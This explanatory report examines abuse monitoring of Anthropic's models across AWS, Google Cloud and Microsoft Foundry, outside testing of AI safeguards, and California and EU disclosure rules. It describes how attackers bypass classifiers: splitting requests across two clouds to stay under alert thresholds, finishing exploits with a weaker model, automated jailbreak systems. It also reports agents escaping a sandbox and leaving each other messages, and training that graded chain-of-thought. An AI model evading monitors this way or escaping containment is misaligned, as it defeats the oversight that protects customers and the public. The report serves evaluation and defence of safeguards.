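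The table shows who did what for Anthropic's covered models in November 2026.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose terms govern the data | AWS's | Presumably Anthropic's | Google's and Anthropic's | Anthropic's |
| Who holds the 30-day records | AWS | Anthropic | Google | Anthropic |
| Whose staff may read flagged text | AWS's | Anthropic's | Google's | Anthropic's |
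| Who follows up a suspected violation | AWS | Anthropic | Google | Anthropic |
| Who operates EFS | AWS | Anthropic | Google | Not yet available |

### Duties under the 30-day rule

The real-time classifiers differ least between routes. Anthropic applies its covered-model policies on every platform, and blocked requests on Bedrock also go to an Opus model. The routes differ more in the later analysis of stored traffic.

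On Bedrock, AWS stores the text for up to 30 days, searches it with its own software and doesn't pass it to Anthropic. AWS's documents differ on when its staff may see the text. *Data retention* states that AWS may review Fable traffic "on any request", while *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions human review only for traffic that a classifier has flagged. A bank would want its contract to limit human review to flagged traffic.

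If AWS suspects a violation, it writes to the email address on the customer's account, and it may suspend access if nobody answers. At a large bank, that address could belong to whoever opened the account years ago. Google's staff may also ask a customer to explain flagged prompts, but Google reserves the right to suspend "Google Cloud services" as well as the AI platform. A bank that runs its website on Google Cloud could therefore lose the website too if it doesn't answer.

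Google Cloud customers accept a separate contract, the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, once for each project. It allows Google to keep prompts and answers outside the customer's account for up to 60 days and, where necessary, have staff read them. Google's documentation gives a limit of 30 days, but the addendum overrides conflicting terms in the rest of the agreement, so a cautious customer should plan for 60. Any employee with the right permission can click to accept, but Google requires that person to have authority to bind the company, so administrators should probably restrict the permission.

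Google keeps these logs in the region the customer chose for the project, while AWS keeps them wherever it processed the request. That location can vary if the customer lets AWS spread requests over several regions. When AWS launched Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, it let customers spread requests across the United States or the whole world, so a European bank's prompts could have been stored on another continent.

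In Foundry, Microsoft manages logins, billing and the interface. It describes Anthropic as the company that operates the model and acts as data processor, the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. As of April, Anthropic also managed the infrastructure the models ran on, according to Meyer's (2026) summary of Microsoft's documentation in *Clarification Need*, a question on Microsoft's support forum. Microsoft has since offered processing inside Azure, but this didn't make Microsoft the processor.

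InfoQ (2026) reported in July that content flagged in Microsoft Foundry could leave Azure for review by Anthropic, and that Foundry had no European data zone for Claude. It quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, had banned using Anthropic's models through Foundry for this reason. Foundry sets data retention for a whole Azure subscription, so a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) has to create a second subscription to use Fable under the 30-day rule.

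Microsoft makes a similar distinction in its own business software. Anthropic models that require retention must be activated separately, and Microsoft says that Anthropic handles their data as an independent processor, not as Microsoft's subcontractor. A company can therefore become subject to Anthropic's terms while working in a Microsoft product.

### Where Bedrock's records went in June

On 9 June, AWS warned that Fable 5 customers' data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary", but Anthropic stated on its help page that the data would stay in AWS. Both statements were online on 11 June, when The Context's *Mythos Has a Hidden Price* (2026) noted the inconsistency, so the help page was not a later correction.

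Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, suggested in a post for Securosis that both could be true if the records stayed on Amazon's storage and Anthropic's software and approved reviewers read them there. That would still have given Anthropic access to the data, which many Bedrock customers had wanted to avoid.

The software settings support Amazon's account of who had access. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the only retention setting Fable accepted was `provider_data_share`. AWS explained in its documentation at the time that this setting instructed it to keep data and share it with model providers. It was still the only setting allowed when the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tested Fable on 5 July, after the models' suspension, according to its *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026).

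Between 5 July and 1 September, AWS changed the rule by introducing `aws_review`, under which Amazon's staff do any human review and nothing goes to Anthropic. It applies to Fable 5 as well as the later versions. AWS's June warning described the permission customers gave at launch, and Anthropic's help page matches AWS's current arrangement.

AWS says the old setting no longer causes any sharing, even for customers who left it on, but doesn't say in its current documentation whether Anthropic received any text before the change. A customer that used Fable on Bedrock in June or early July would have to ask, particularly if any of its prompts were flagged, because flagged text can be kept beyond the 30 days.

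The change dealt with much of the criticism. Farris had argued that Bedrock's value lay in its neutrality, and that without it the service was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". InfoQ quoted a healthcare customer who had a patient-data contract with Amazon and wondered whether it now needed another with Anthropic. That question is less pressing if Anthropic doesn't receive the text. But Bedrock customers haven't regained all the privacy they had before Fable. An earlier edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* promised that no person would review their prompts or answers, but Amazon's staff may now review them when customers use Fable.

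Farris also complained that AWS introduced the setting without warning, and that anyone with a suitable key could turn on sharing for an entire account before the security team knew the setting existed. AWS now documents a policy that blocks such changes across an organisation. Administrators have to check that the policy covers every Bedrock interface, because Classmethod found that two of them stored the setting separately.

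Google's documentation still conflicts with Anthropic's in a similar way. The November edition of Google Cloud's abuse monitoring page, *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, while Anthropic's help page says the data stays in Google's cloud. Google's sentence could be left over from June, since it names only the version 5 models. But Google has changed another sentence since August, when the page said that Google used automated tools to analyse the logs. It now says that "Google and Model Providers" do. Anthropic's software may therefore read the records inside Google's cloud, much as Farris suggested for Amazon. It is safer for customers to assume that it can until the two companies agree on a description.

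### What EFS changes

With EFS, the records move to storage the customer controls. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the monitoring, and the whole data flow stays in the provider's environment, as Help Net Security reports. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic appears to operate the monitoring, as it does for direct customers.

Anthropic promised "equivalent controls" on all three clouds, but equivalent controls over storage and keys don't guarantee equally good detection. If Anthropic finds a new attack pattern and updates its monitoring, AWS and Google may need to install the update before their customers benefit. A buyer should ask how long that takes and whether customers get the same version wherever they buy the model.

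It is also less clear who learns of an EFS alert. The customer gets it on every route. Anthropic gets its own notice in the arrangement it described to Bloomberg, but if AWS runs the monitoring and nothing leaves AWS, Anthropic may have to depend on AWS to tell it. AWS used to reserve the right to share classifier statistics, without the text, with model providers, but the November edition of its abuse-detection page doesn't mention this.

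AWS has set 31 December 2026 as the end date for the temporary ZDR exemption on Bedrock, while Anthropic says only that the exemption is available for a limited time. After that date, AWS will keep all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, so an exempt bank that wants to avoid AWS-held records has to be ready to use EFS by then. AWS has also become more involved in deciding who qualifies. The October edition of its *Data retention* told customers to ask Anthropic about eligibility, but the November edition tells them to ask AWS.

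Until Foundry supports EFS, its customers can let Anthropic retain their data, seek the temporary exemption or stay on older models. Microsoft advertises ZDR for Claude in Foundry, but customers who read only that statement could miss that Anthropic normally rules out ZDR for its strongest models.

### Abuse monitoring for Gemini and OpenAI's models

Google applies lighter monitoring to most of its own models than to Fable. For an ordinary Gemini model, classifiers check the traffic. If they detect something suspicious, Google may store the prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default, but those who signed up under Google's online terms are not. The August version of Google's page included a form for requesting an exemption, but the November version doesn't.

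Google has special terms for one model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), whose name suggests looser safeguards for security work. Google may log all of the model's prompts and answers inside the customer's own environment for up to 30 days. Google's software can also turn the text into "anonymized shingles". In computing, shingles are short, overlapping fragments that let a program recognise similar texts without comparing them in full. Google's staff may read flagged prompts from customers on the online terms, but they don't review the logs of customers with a master agreement.

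This resembles EFS, and Google similarly describes a 30-day record as meeting zero-retention standards because the record stays with the customer and nobody at Google reads it. Google doesn't charge for the storage, whereas EFS customers pay their cloud provider. EFS lets customers encrypt the logs with their own key, but Google doesn't encrypt its logs this way.

Google logs all traffic to Fable and Mythos, and to every version of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. If a bank sent the same harmless question to an ordinary Gemini model and to Fable, Google would normally store only the copy sent to Fable. Some providers offer zero data retention (ZDR) for particular models, but they have to approve each exemption.

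The difference may come from what the other companies require, not from a judgement that their models are more dangerous. OpenAI, at least, doesn't seem to require the same record on every cloud, because AWS stores traffic to OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock only when classifiers flag it. A company choosing between clouds for an OpenAI model should therefore compare the monitoring terms as well as the price.

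Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure under its own terms. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that helps companies negotiate software contracts, says Microsoft stores prompts for 30 days to monitor for abuse unless the customer applies for an exception and Microsoft grants it. The exception wouldn't determine how Anthropic handles Claude traffic in Foundry, since Anthropic is the data processor there. Before relying on an exception, a bank should ask Microsoft in writing who can read flagged prompts and whether the exception covers OpenAI's newest models.

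### An attack split between two clouds

Suppose the bank uses Fable through both Bedrock and Google Cloud, and a thief steals a key for each. If the thief splits the earlier example's forty suspicious requests evenly between the two clouds, AWS and Google each see only twenty. That is enough evidence for a probability of about 0.3%, compared with 92% for all forty.

If each cloud's system raised an alert when the probability of an attack reached 50%, it would take 35 suspicious requests to trigger one. The thief could therefore send 34 through each cloud, 68 in total, without an alert. Under the example's assumptions, the same 68 requests in one account would indicate an attack with near certainty.

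The 30-day rule doesn't solve this, because AWS and Google each hold half of the evidence. Anthropic doesn't receive the Bedrock records from AWS, so it can't combine the two halves even if its software can read Google's logs. EFS would place both sets of records in the bank's storage, but in two clouds with separate monitoring, and the bank can't open the sealed records to compare them itself.

If a company keeps its own readable logs, it could search the logs from both clouds together. Without such logs, it might do better to send all of its Claude traffic through one route, though a suspension or outage there would stop all of that traffic.

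## Who has tested the safeguards, and what they found

Most published evidence about how well these safeguards work comes from the companies that built them. Outsiders have also tested the safeguards, but the most independent testers have often had the least access. The table lists the main kinds of check, roughly from least to most independent.

| Check | What the tester had access to | Who chose what to publish |
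|---|---|---|
| Provider's own tests | Everything, including real traffic | The provider |
| Paid outside testers | The model with its safeguards on | The provider, in its system card |
| Bug bounties | The model or its classifiers, with a reward for breaking them | The provider |
| Government institutes | In Anthropic's 2025 account: unreleased classifiers, unguarded models and classifier scores | Anthropic, for that account |
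| Embedded evaluators | Internal records and some employees | The evaluator, after the company removes confidential material |
| Public scorecards | Public documents and a survey | The organisation giving the grades |

### Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports two kinds of test on its cyber classifiers. In the one that measures whether they recognise harmful work, the classifiers flagged essentially all of the examples. But Anthropic chose the examples, and a test that a classifier already passes in full can't show whether the next version is better.

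The other test measures whether an attacker can get around the classifiers. An automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the model, learns when it has been blocked, and can go back and try something else. A program then checks whether the attack worked, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answers. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

Anthropic can also test its classifiers on real traffic, which outsiders can't do. It took a sample of cyber-related sessions from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. The comparison depends on the language model having sorted the sessions correctly.

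Anthropic separately tested Fable 5.1 without the classifiers and monitoring, sending it harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Over the API, with no system prompt, 94.67% of its answers were harmless, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. In Anthropic's own app, which adds safety instructions in the system prompt, the figure for Fable 5.1 was 99.53%, so the share of harmful answers was about eleven times as high over the API.

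Anthropic grades these answers strictly. Some answers that discouraged drug use but included practical details count as harmful. But Fable 5.1 also did much worse over the API in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, where it responded appropriately 60% of the time, compared with 94% in the app. A hospital that builds a chatbot on the API doesn't get the app's instructions, so it would have to write and test its own.

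### The August 2026 Risk Report

All of these results assume that the safeguards are switched on when they should be, which isn't always true. Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report of 14 August that contractor chats had run without biological classifiers for eleven months. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to the platforms where contractors rate and test models, and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026.

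Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search these exchanges for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and 30 of the safety tests. They found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses, but nothing clearly concerning.

How reassuring this is depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate that from the safety tests, because it knows which of them were meant to draw out harmful biology. If there were 400 such conversations and Sonnet 5 flagged 378, it probably missed little elsewhere, but the review would be much less reassuring if there were 4,000. The Next Web doesn't give the total.

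The same platforms had a second failure. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained an API key and were using models for purposes outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Claude Mythos Preview without biological classifiers blocking their requests. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

A bounty on the classifiers would not have uncovered either problem, because participants attack a classifier that is running. Finding one that is switched off requires listing every route to the model and checking each one. Anthropic concluded that there was now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

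Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February rated the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", but did not account for the contractor platforms. Because of the discovery, Anthropic now says the risk in February was low, which is one step higher.

Other failures in the August report concern training. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists several, including agents that had access to sensitive resources but ran without monitoring or restrictions, and a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had also repeatedly exposed the model's chain of thought to grading. A model that learns to write reasoning its graders like may stop showing what it is really doing, which is a problem for any monitor that reads that reasoning, as EFS may do.

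Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review a draft of the report's section on misalignment, with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, the model called the section largely faithful but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, which it considered among the most informative. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but kept the redaction. The model had more access than most outside reviewers get, but it was reviewing a judgement about models like itself for the company that trained it.

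### Paid testers and "no critical-severity jailbreak"

Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned two companies to attack its cyber safeguards, and a third, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker against them. Anthropic summarises the results in the system card.

| Tester | Effort | Result, as Anthropic reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; four with help from a weaker model |
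| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan | 24 files with known flaws; 200 harmful or dual-use questions | No working exploits; useful answers to two dual-use questions |

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that Fable had given only help its policy allows. In one case, Fable found and fixed a flaw. In the other ten, the testers obtained pieces of work that were harmless or defensive by themselves. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the steps that made it dangerous. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable, but the card includes no test of this.

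No single answer broke Anthropic's rules, so by those rules the classifiers had worked, but the testers still got four exploits. Monitoring across requests is meant to catch this kind of misuse, but this case is difficult because the most incriminating requests went to another model. If that model belonged to another company, Anthropic's records would contain only the harmless requests.

ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* quotes the conclusion that Anthropic gave at launch: it had "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". The term comes from a framework that Anthropic began developing in mid-2026 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

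- how much it adds to what the attacker could already do
- how many different harmful tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak scores high on all four, so a serious jailbreak can fall short of critical. Suppose an expert spent a month finding a way to make Fable write exploits for one brand of banking software. The jailbreak would be narrow and hard to discover, so it probably wouldn't count as critical, but it would matter a great deal to a bank that used the software.

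Anthropic says nobody has found a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, and it doesn't count the technique Amazon's researchers used to get one exploit out of the model. That technique still led to export controls in June, and the model was taken offline for more than two weeks as a result.

The conclusion also depends on how hard people looked. Seventy-four hours is less than two weeks of full-time work for one person, while the group Anthropic calls GTG-10007 ran its research into software flaws for at least a month, much of it unattended.

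### What a bounty result is worth

SC Media reports that a public bug bounty for Fable 5, in which the company pays people who find weaknesses, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any forbidden request. Two jailbreaks worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none, though other outside partners found a handful.

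In October, Anthropic published a comparison that makes results like these harder to trust. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, it had run bounties on the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It then gave the same task to an automated system it had built to attack its own models. The test covered 24 combinations of 8 bounty questions and 3 generations of Anthropic's production classifiers. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 combinations and tied it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

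The system is unlikely to have beaten the best human on all eight questions by luck. If the two were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries, even counting the three generations of classifier as a single test.

Passing the bounty therefore reflected the participants' limits more than the classifier's strength, because a more persistent attacker could, within two days, get at least as far as they had. A bounty can prove that a classifier has a weakness, but when nobody wins, it shows only that the classifier was too hard for those participants to beat with the reward and time offered. Anthropic relied partly on bounties to assess its classifiers for the February Risk Report, so some of the evidence for that rating was weaker than it looked.

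Anthropic published who won the comparison but not the scores, so the best human entry on a question may have been a partial success, and the system may have done only slightly better. Anthropic also doesn't say in its roadmap what access the system had. An attacker inside the company might see classifier scores, and nobody would close its account for probing too often. Criminals couldn't easily copy a system that relied on advantages like these, but if it used only what an ordinary customer can see, they may be able to build something similar once they have a strong enough model without safeguards.

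Results from automated attackers also vary. Gray Swan's attacker got almost nothing useful past Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Perhaps those safeguards are stronger than the biology classifiers, or perhaps Anthropic's attacker is better than Gray Swan's. Running Anthropic's attacker against the cyber classifiers would help settle this.

The result is partly good news, because Anthropic can use the same tool to attack each new classifier for two days before release and fix what it finds, instead of waiting months for bounty results. That would be especially useful for an urgent replacement like the one it trained in June. Anthropic plans to publish a longer account of the system.

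### Government testers

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, have had more access to Anthropic's classifiers than most outsiders get. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they received early versions of the classifiers, models with all, some or none of their safeguards, design documents, lists of known weaknesses, and the detailed rules on what to block. The testers could also see the score a classifier gave each attempt, so they knew when they were getting closer to bypassing it.

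The testers found several universal jailbreaks, some before release and some after. Anthropic fixed most of the reported problems individually, but one jailbreak led it to redesign the structure of its safeguards. The testers had also built software that could automatically improve a weak jailbreak until it was universal. They did this a year before Anthropic's own automated system beat its bounty, so the bounty result should not have been a complete surprise.

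These findings concern classifiers from the time of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic has since replaced, so they are more useful as evidence about testing than about current safeguards. Testers who could see the classifiers' scores and designs found universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic says this access made more sophisticated discoveries possible. Anthropic doesn't mention comparable access in its account of the paid tests on Fable 5.1, so the testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than it would be if they had known how the classifiers worked.

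The arrangement was voluntary, and the 2025 account is Anthropic's own. It is fairly candid, since it leads with how officials broke the company's product. But readers can't tell from it how long each jailbreak worked after release, or whether the testers found problems that Anthropic left out. After Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic announced closer work with the US government on testing before release, but gave no results.

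### Reviewers with inside access

Evaluators who work inside a company could check things that bounty participants can't, such as whether a classifier is running on every route. METR has attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps in both, but that monitoring covers the companies' own use of their models, not customers' traffic. OpenAI's November agreement with four assessors also focuses on research and training. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators, and set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support them, including how to pay for them and protect their independence.

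METR's review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report shows the value of letting a reviewer publish its own conclusion. In that part, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on material that Anthropic had not made public, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The review criticized the argument, so the risk itself may still have been very low.

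Anthropic planned to revise the section in response. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes. It advised people to read the original review because that one was based on the report as Anthropic first wrote it. If Anthropic had published only the corrected text, readers would not have known how weak the first version was.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a comparable review of the August report, but thezvi reports that it had not done so, and thinks it should request one next time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules on selecting reviewers and giving them access. thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem by itself, since it missed its own models' break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search.

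GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* similarly finds that Risk Reports in general are valuable for transparency but still depend largely on self-reporting. Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. After disclosing three incidents in July, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO 42001 certificates

A bank's compliance team will usually ask a supplier for a different kind of document, such as a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over the data it handles. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether its systems process data correctly. A Type 1 report assesses the design of those controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

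ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certifier checks that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, that it assesses the risks of its systems, and that it has a process for finding and correcting problems. Anthropic lists its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on its Transparency Hub.

Both are useful for deciding whether to trust a supplier with data, but they don't measure how much misuse a safety system detects. Suppose a provider requires staff to review every severe alert within a day. An auditor could take 50 of these alerts from the past year and confirm that staff had reviewed all of them on time. The sample would leave out any attack that never raised an alert, so the provider would pass whether its classifiers caught 95% of attacks or 5%.

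A certifier might catch a failure like the one on the contractor platforms if it happened to ask for proof that the classifiers ran on every route. But a certificate covers only the systems in its scope, and Anthropic's February Risk Report missed these platforms even though its purpose was to find such risks. A buyer should ask whether the scope includes the monitoring it plans to use, and treat the answer as information about data security.

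### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on their public record. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. The top three companies were the same as before.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
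| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, but buyers shouldn't read much into this, because it missed the higher grade by 0.02 points. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so it's also impossible to tell whether the experts broadly agreed or one harsh marker made the difference.

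The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. They wanted OpenAI to end its leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. They also advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection, a fair point about systems like EFS and PSP that look for misuse after the model has answered.

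Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai supplied some of the evidence by answering the institute's survey, which covered subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. But neither the survey nor the public documents let the experts test a safeguard themselves. Anthropic's good grade for information sharing reflects how much it discloses, including about its failures, so a company with better classifiers could get a worse grade if it disclosed less.

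The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5. The grades therefore don't reflect the hidden safeguard, the 30-day retention rule or either company's new monitoring.

### What is public about EFS and PSP

None of the tests above measured EFS or PSP. The government work dates from 2025, Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 results on the day it announced EFS, and the bounties and paid tests targeted the classifiers that act during a request. For the newer systems, buyers mostly have the companies' descriptions and early customers' opinions.

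The testimonials from Anthropic's customers and Abridge's testimonial for PSP include no detection or false-positive rates. The closest figure for time to alert is Bloomberg's mention of 15-minute scans under EFS, which isn't a promised alert time. The companies that tried EFS or PSP early were all customers or business partners of the provider, so their trials weren't independent tests. OpenAI's white paper on PSP is the natural place to look for more.

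A single detection rate wouldn't be enough. A system might catch nine in ten attacks that send forty requests from one account but almost none that spread the same requests over five companies. A useful test would report the two rates separately, along with how long each attack lasted and how long the alert took. An outside tester could run it from a customer's account, with the provider's permission, because the customer receives the alerts. The October result is a reason to use an automated attacker as well as people.

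False positives are harder for an outsider to measure, because the test requires samples of ordinary work instead of staged attacks. The provider can't easily measure them either, because under EFS or PSP it doesn't normally see the flagged text. Any public false-positive rate will therefore depend on customers investigating their alerts and reporting false alarms as carefully as real attacks.

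## What California and the European Union require providers to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice. California mainly requires providers to publish information about their safety systems, while the EU expects them to send the full details to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office.

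### Who discloses what, and to whom

Most of SB 53's duties apply to "large frontier developers". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines these as companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the Code expected only 5 to 15 providers to be subject to these rules, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had not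 signed by late July 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The AI Act still applies to Meta, which has to show compliance in some other way.

The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. A company that trained a very capable model efficiently enough could stay below California's threshold, and outsiders would find this hard to check. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update the definitions.

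| | SB 53 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Summaries of the framework and of the report on each model, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Sent only to an authority | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months; incident reports | Full framework, full report on each model, incident reports |
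| What the company may leave out | Trade secrets and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or as other laws require; it must explain the redaction | From public summaries, details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive business information; from the regulator's copy of a model report, only what national security law requires |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
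| Independent assessment | Not required | Required before release, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. In California, only the attorney general can sue. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who work on these risks and report violations.

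SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. The ban isn't limited to the required documents, so it could apply to a launch announcement. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It doesn't cover exaggerated claims about customers' privacy.

### What the rules require of safeguards

SB 53 is brief about the safeguards around a model. The framework must describe the company's approach to applying mitigations, reviewing their adequacy before deployment, and using third parties to assess them. The codified text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* doesn't mention classifiers, monitoring across requests or stored prompts.

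The duty also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a thief used a bank's stolen key and directed every step of the attack, it would probably not count, however much the thief stole. A provider could therefore comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about how it detects stolen keys.

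The Code requires more. A provider's safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. The provider must test whether they work as planned and whether anyone has bypassed them or switched them off. It must also describe all of them and their limitations in its report to the AI Office. The Code gives filtering and vetted access only as examples, so providers can choose other methods. It is more prescriptive about protecting model weights and lists measures such as 256-bit encryption.

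Providers also have to monitor a model after release, mainly to check whether its risks are still acceptable rather than to catch individual attackers. "Privacy-preserving logging" is one of the suggested methods, so a system like PSP could qualify. Neither SB 53 nor the Code sets a retention period for customers' prompts or requires a provider to tell users when a safeguard has weakened an answer. Anthropic at first didn't tell users when this happened with Fable 5.

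An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers dropped this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). California returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 813, which creates a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Audit standards are useful, but they don't by themselves require every frontier developer to be audited.

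Under the Code, qualified outside evaluators have to test a model unless it is at least as safe as an earlier one or the provider has searched properly and found nobody suitable. It's less clear whether they also have to test the safeguards, because the Code's evaluation rules cover both capabilities and safeguards but don't divide the work between the provider and the outside evaluators. After release, the provider also has to give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

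### Would the Hugging Face break-in have been reportable?

Most of the incidents that California requires companies to report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A company must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and left each other messages, but lawyers could argue over whether this was deception, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report the break-in to the state. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

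The Code covers serious cyber breaches directly and requires providers to report them within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI linked its model to the breach on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. But OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, before the Code's deadline, and the Commission couldn't impose fines until August.

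### Two companies' documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the framework covers how the company evaluates and reduces the risks of cyber, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. Anthropic had endorsed the law, partly because it leaves developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures.

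Anthropic wrote this framework separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Safety Roadmap. SB 53 makes a company liable for breaking its own framework, so Anthropic probably wouldn't be liable for missing a goal in the roadmap unless the framework repeated that goal or the attorney general persuaded a court to treat the roadmap as part of the framework.

SB 53 allows companies to put their transparency reports in system cards for particular models, such as OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's test results for its safeguards go well beyond the summaries that the law requires, but the card's safeguards chapter is only a summary of an internal report.

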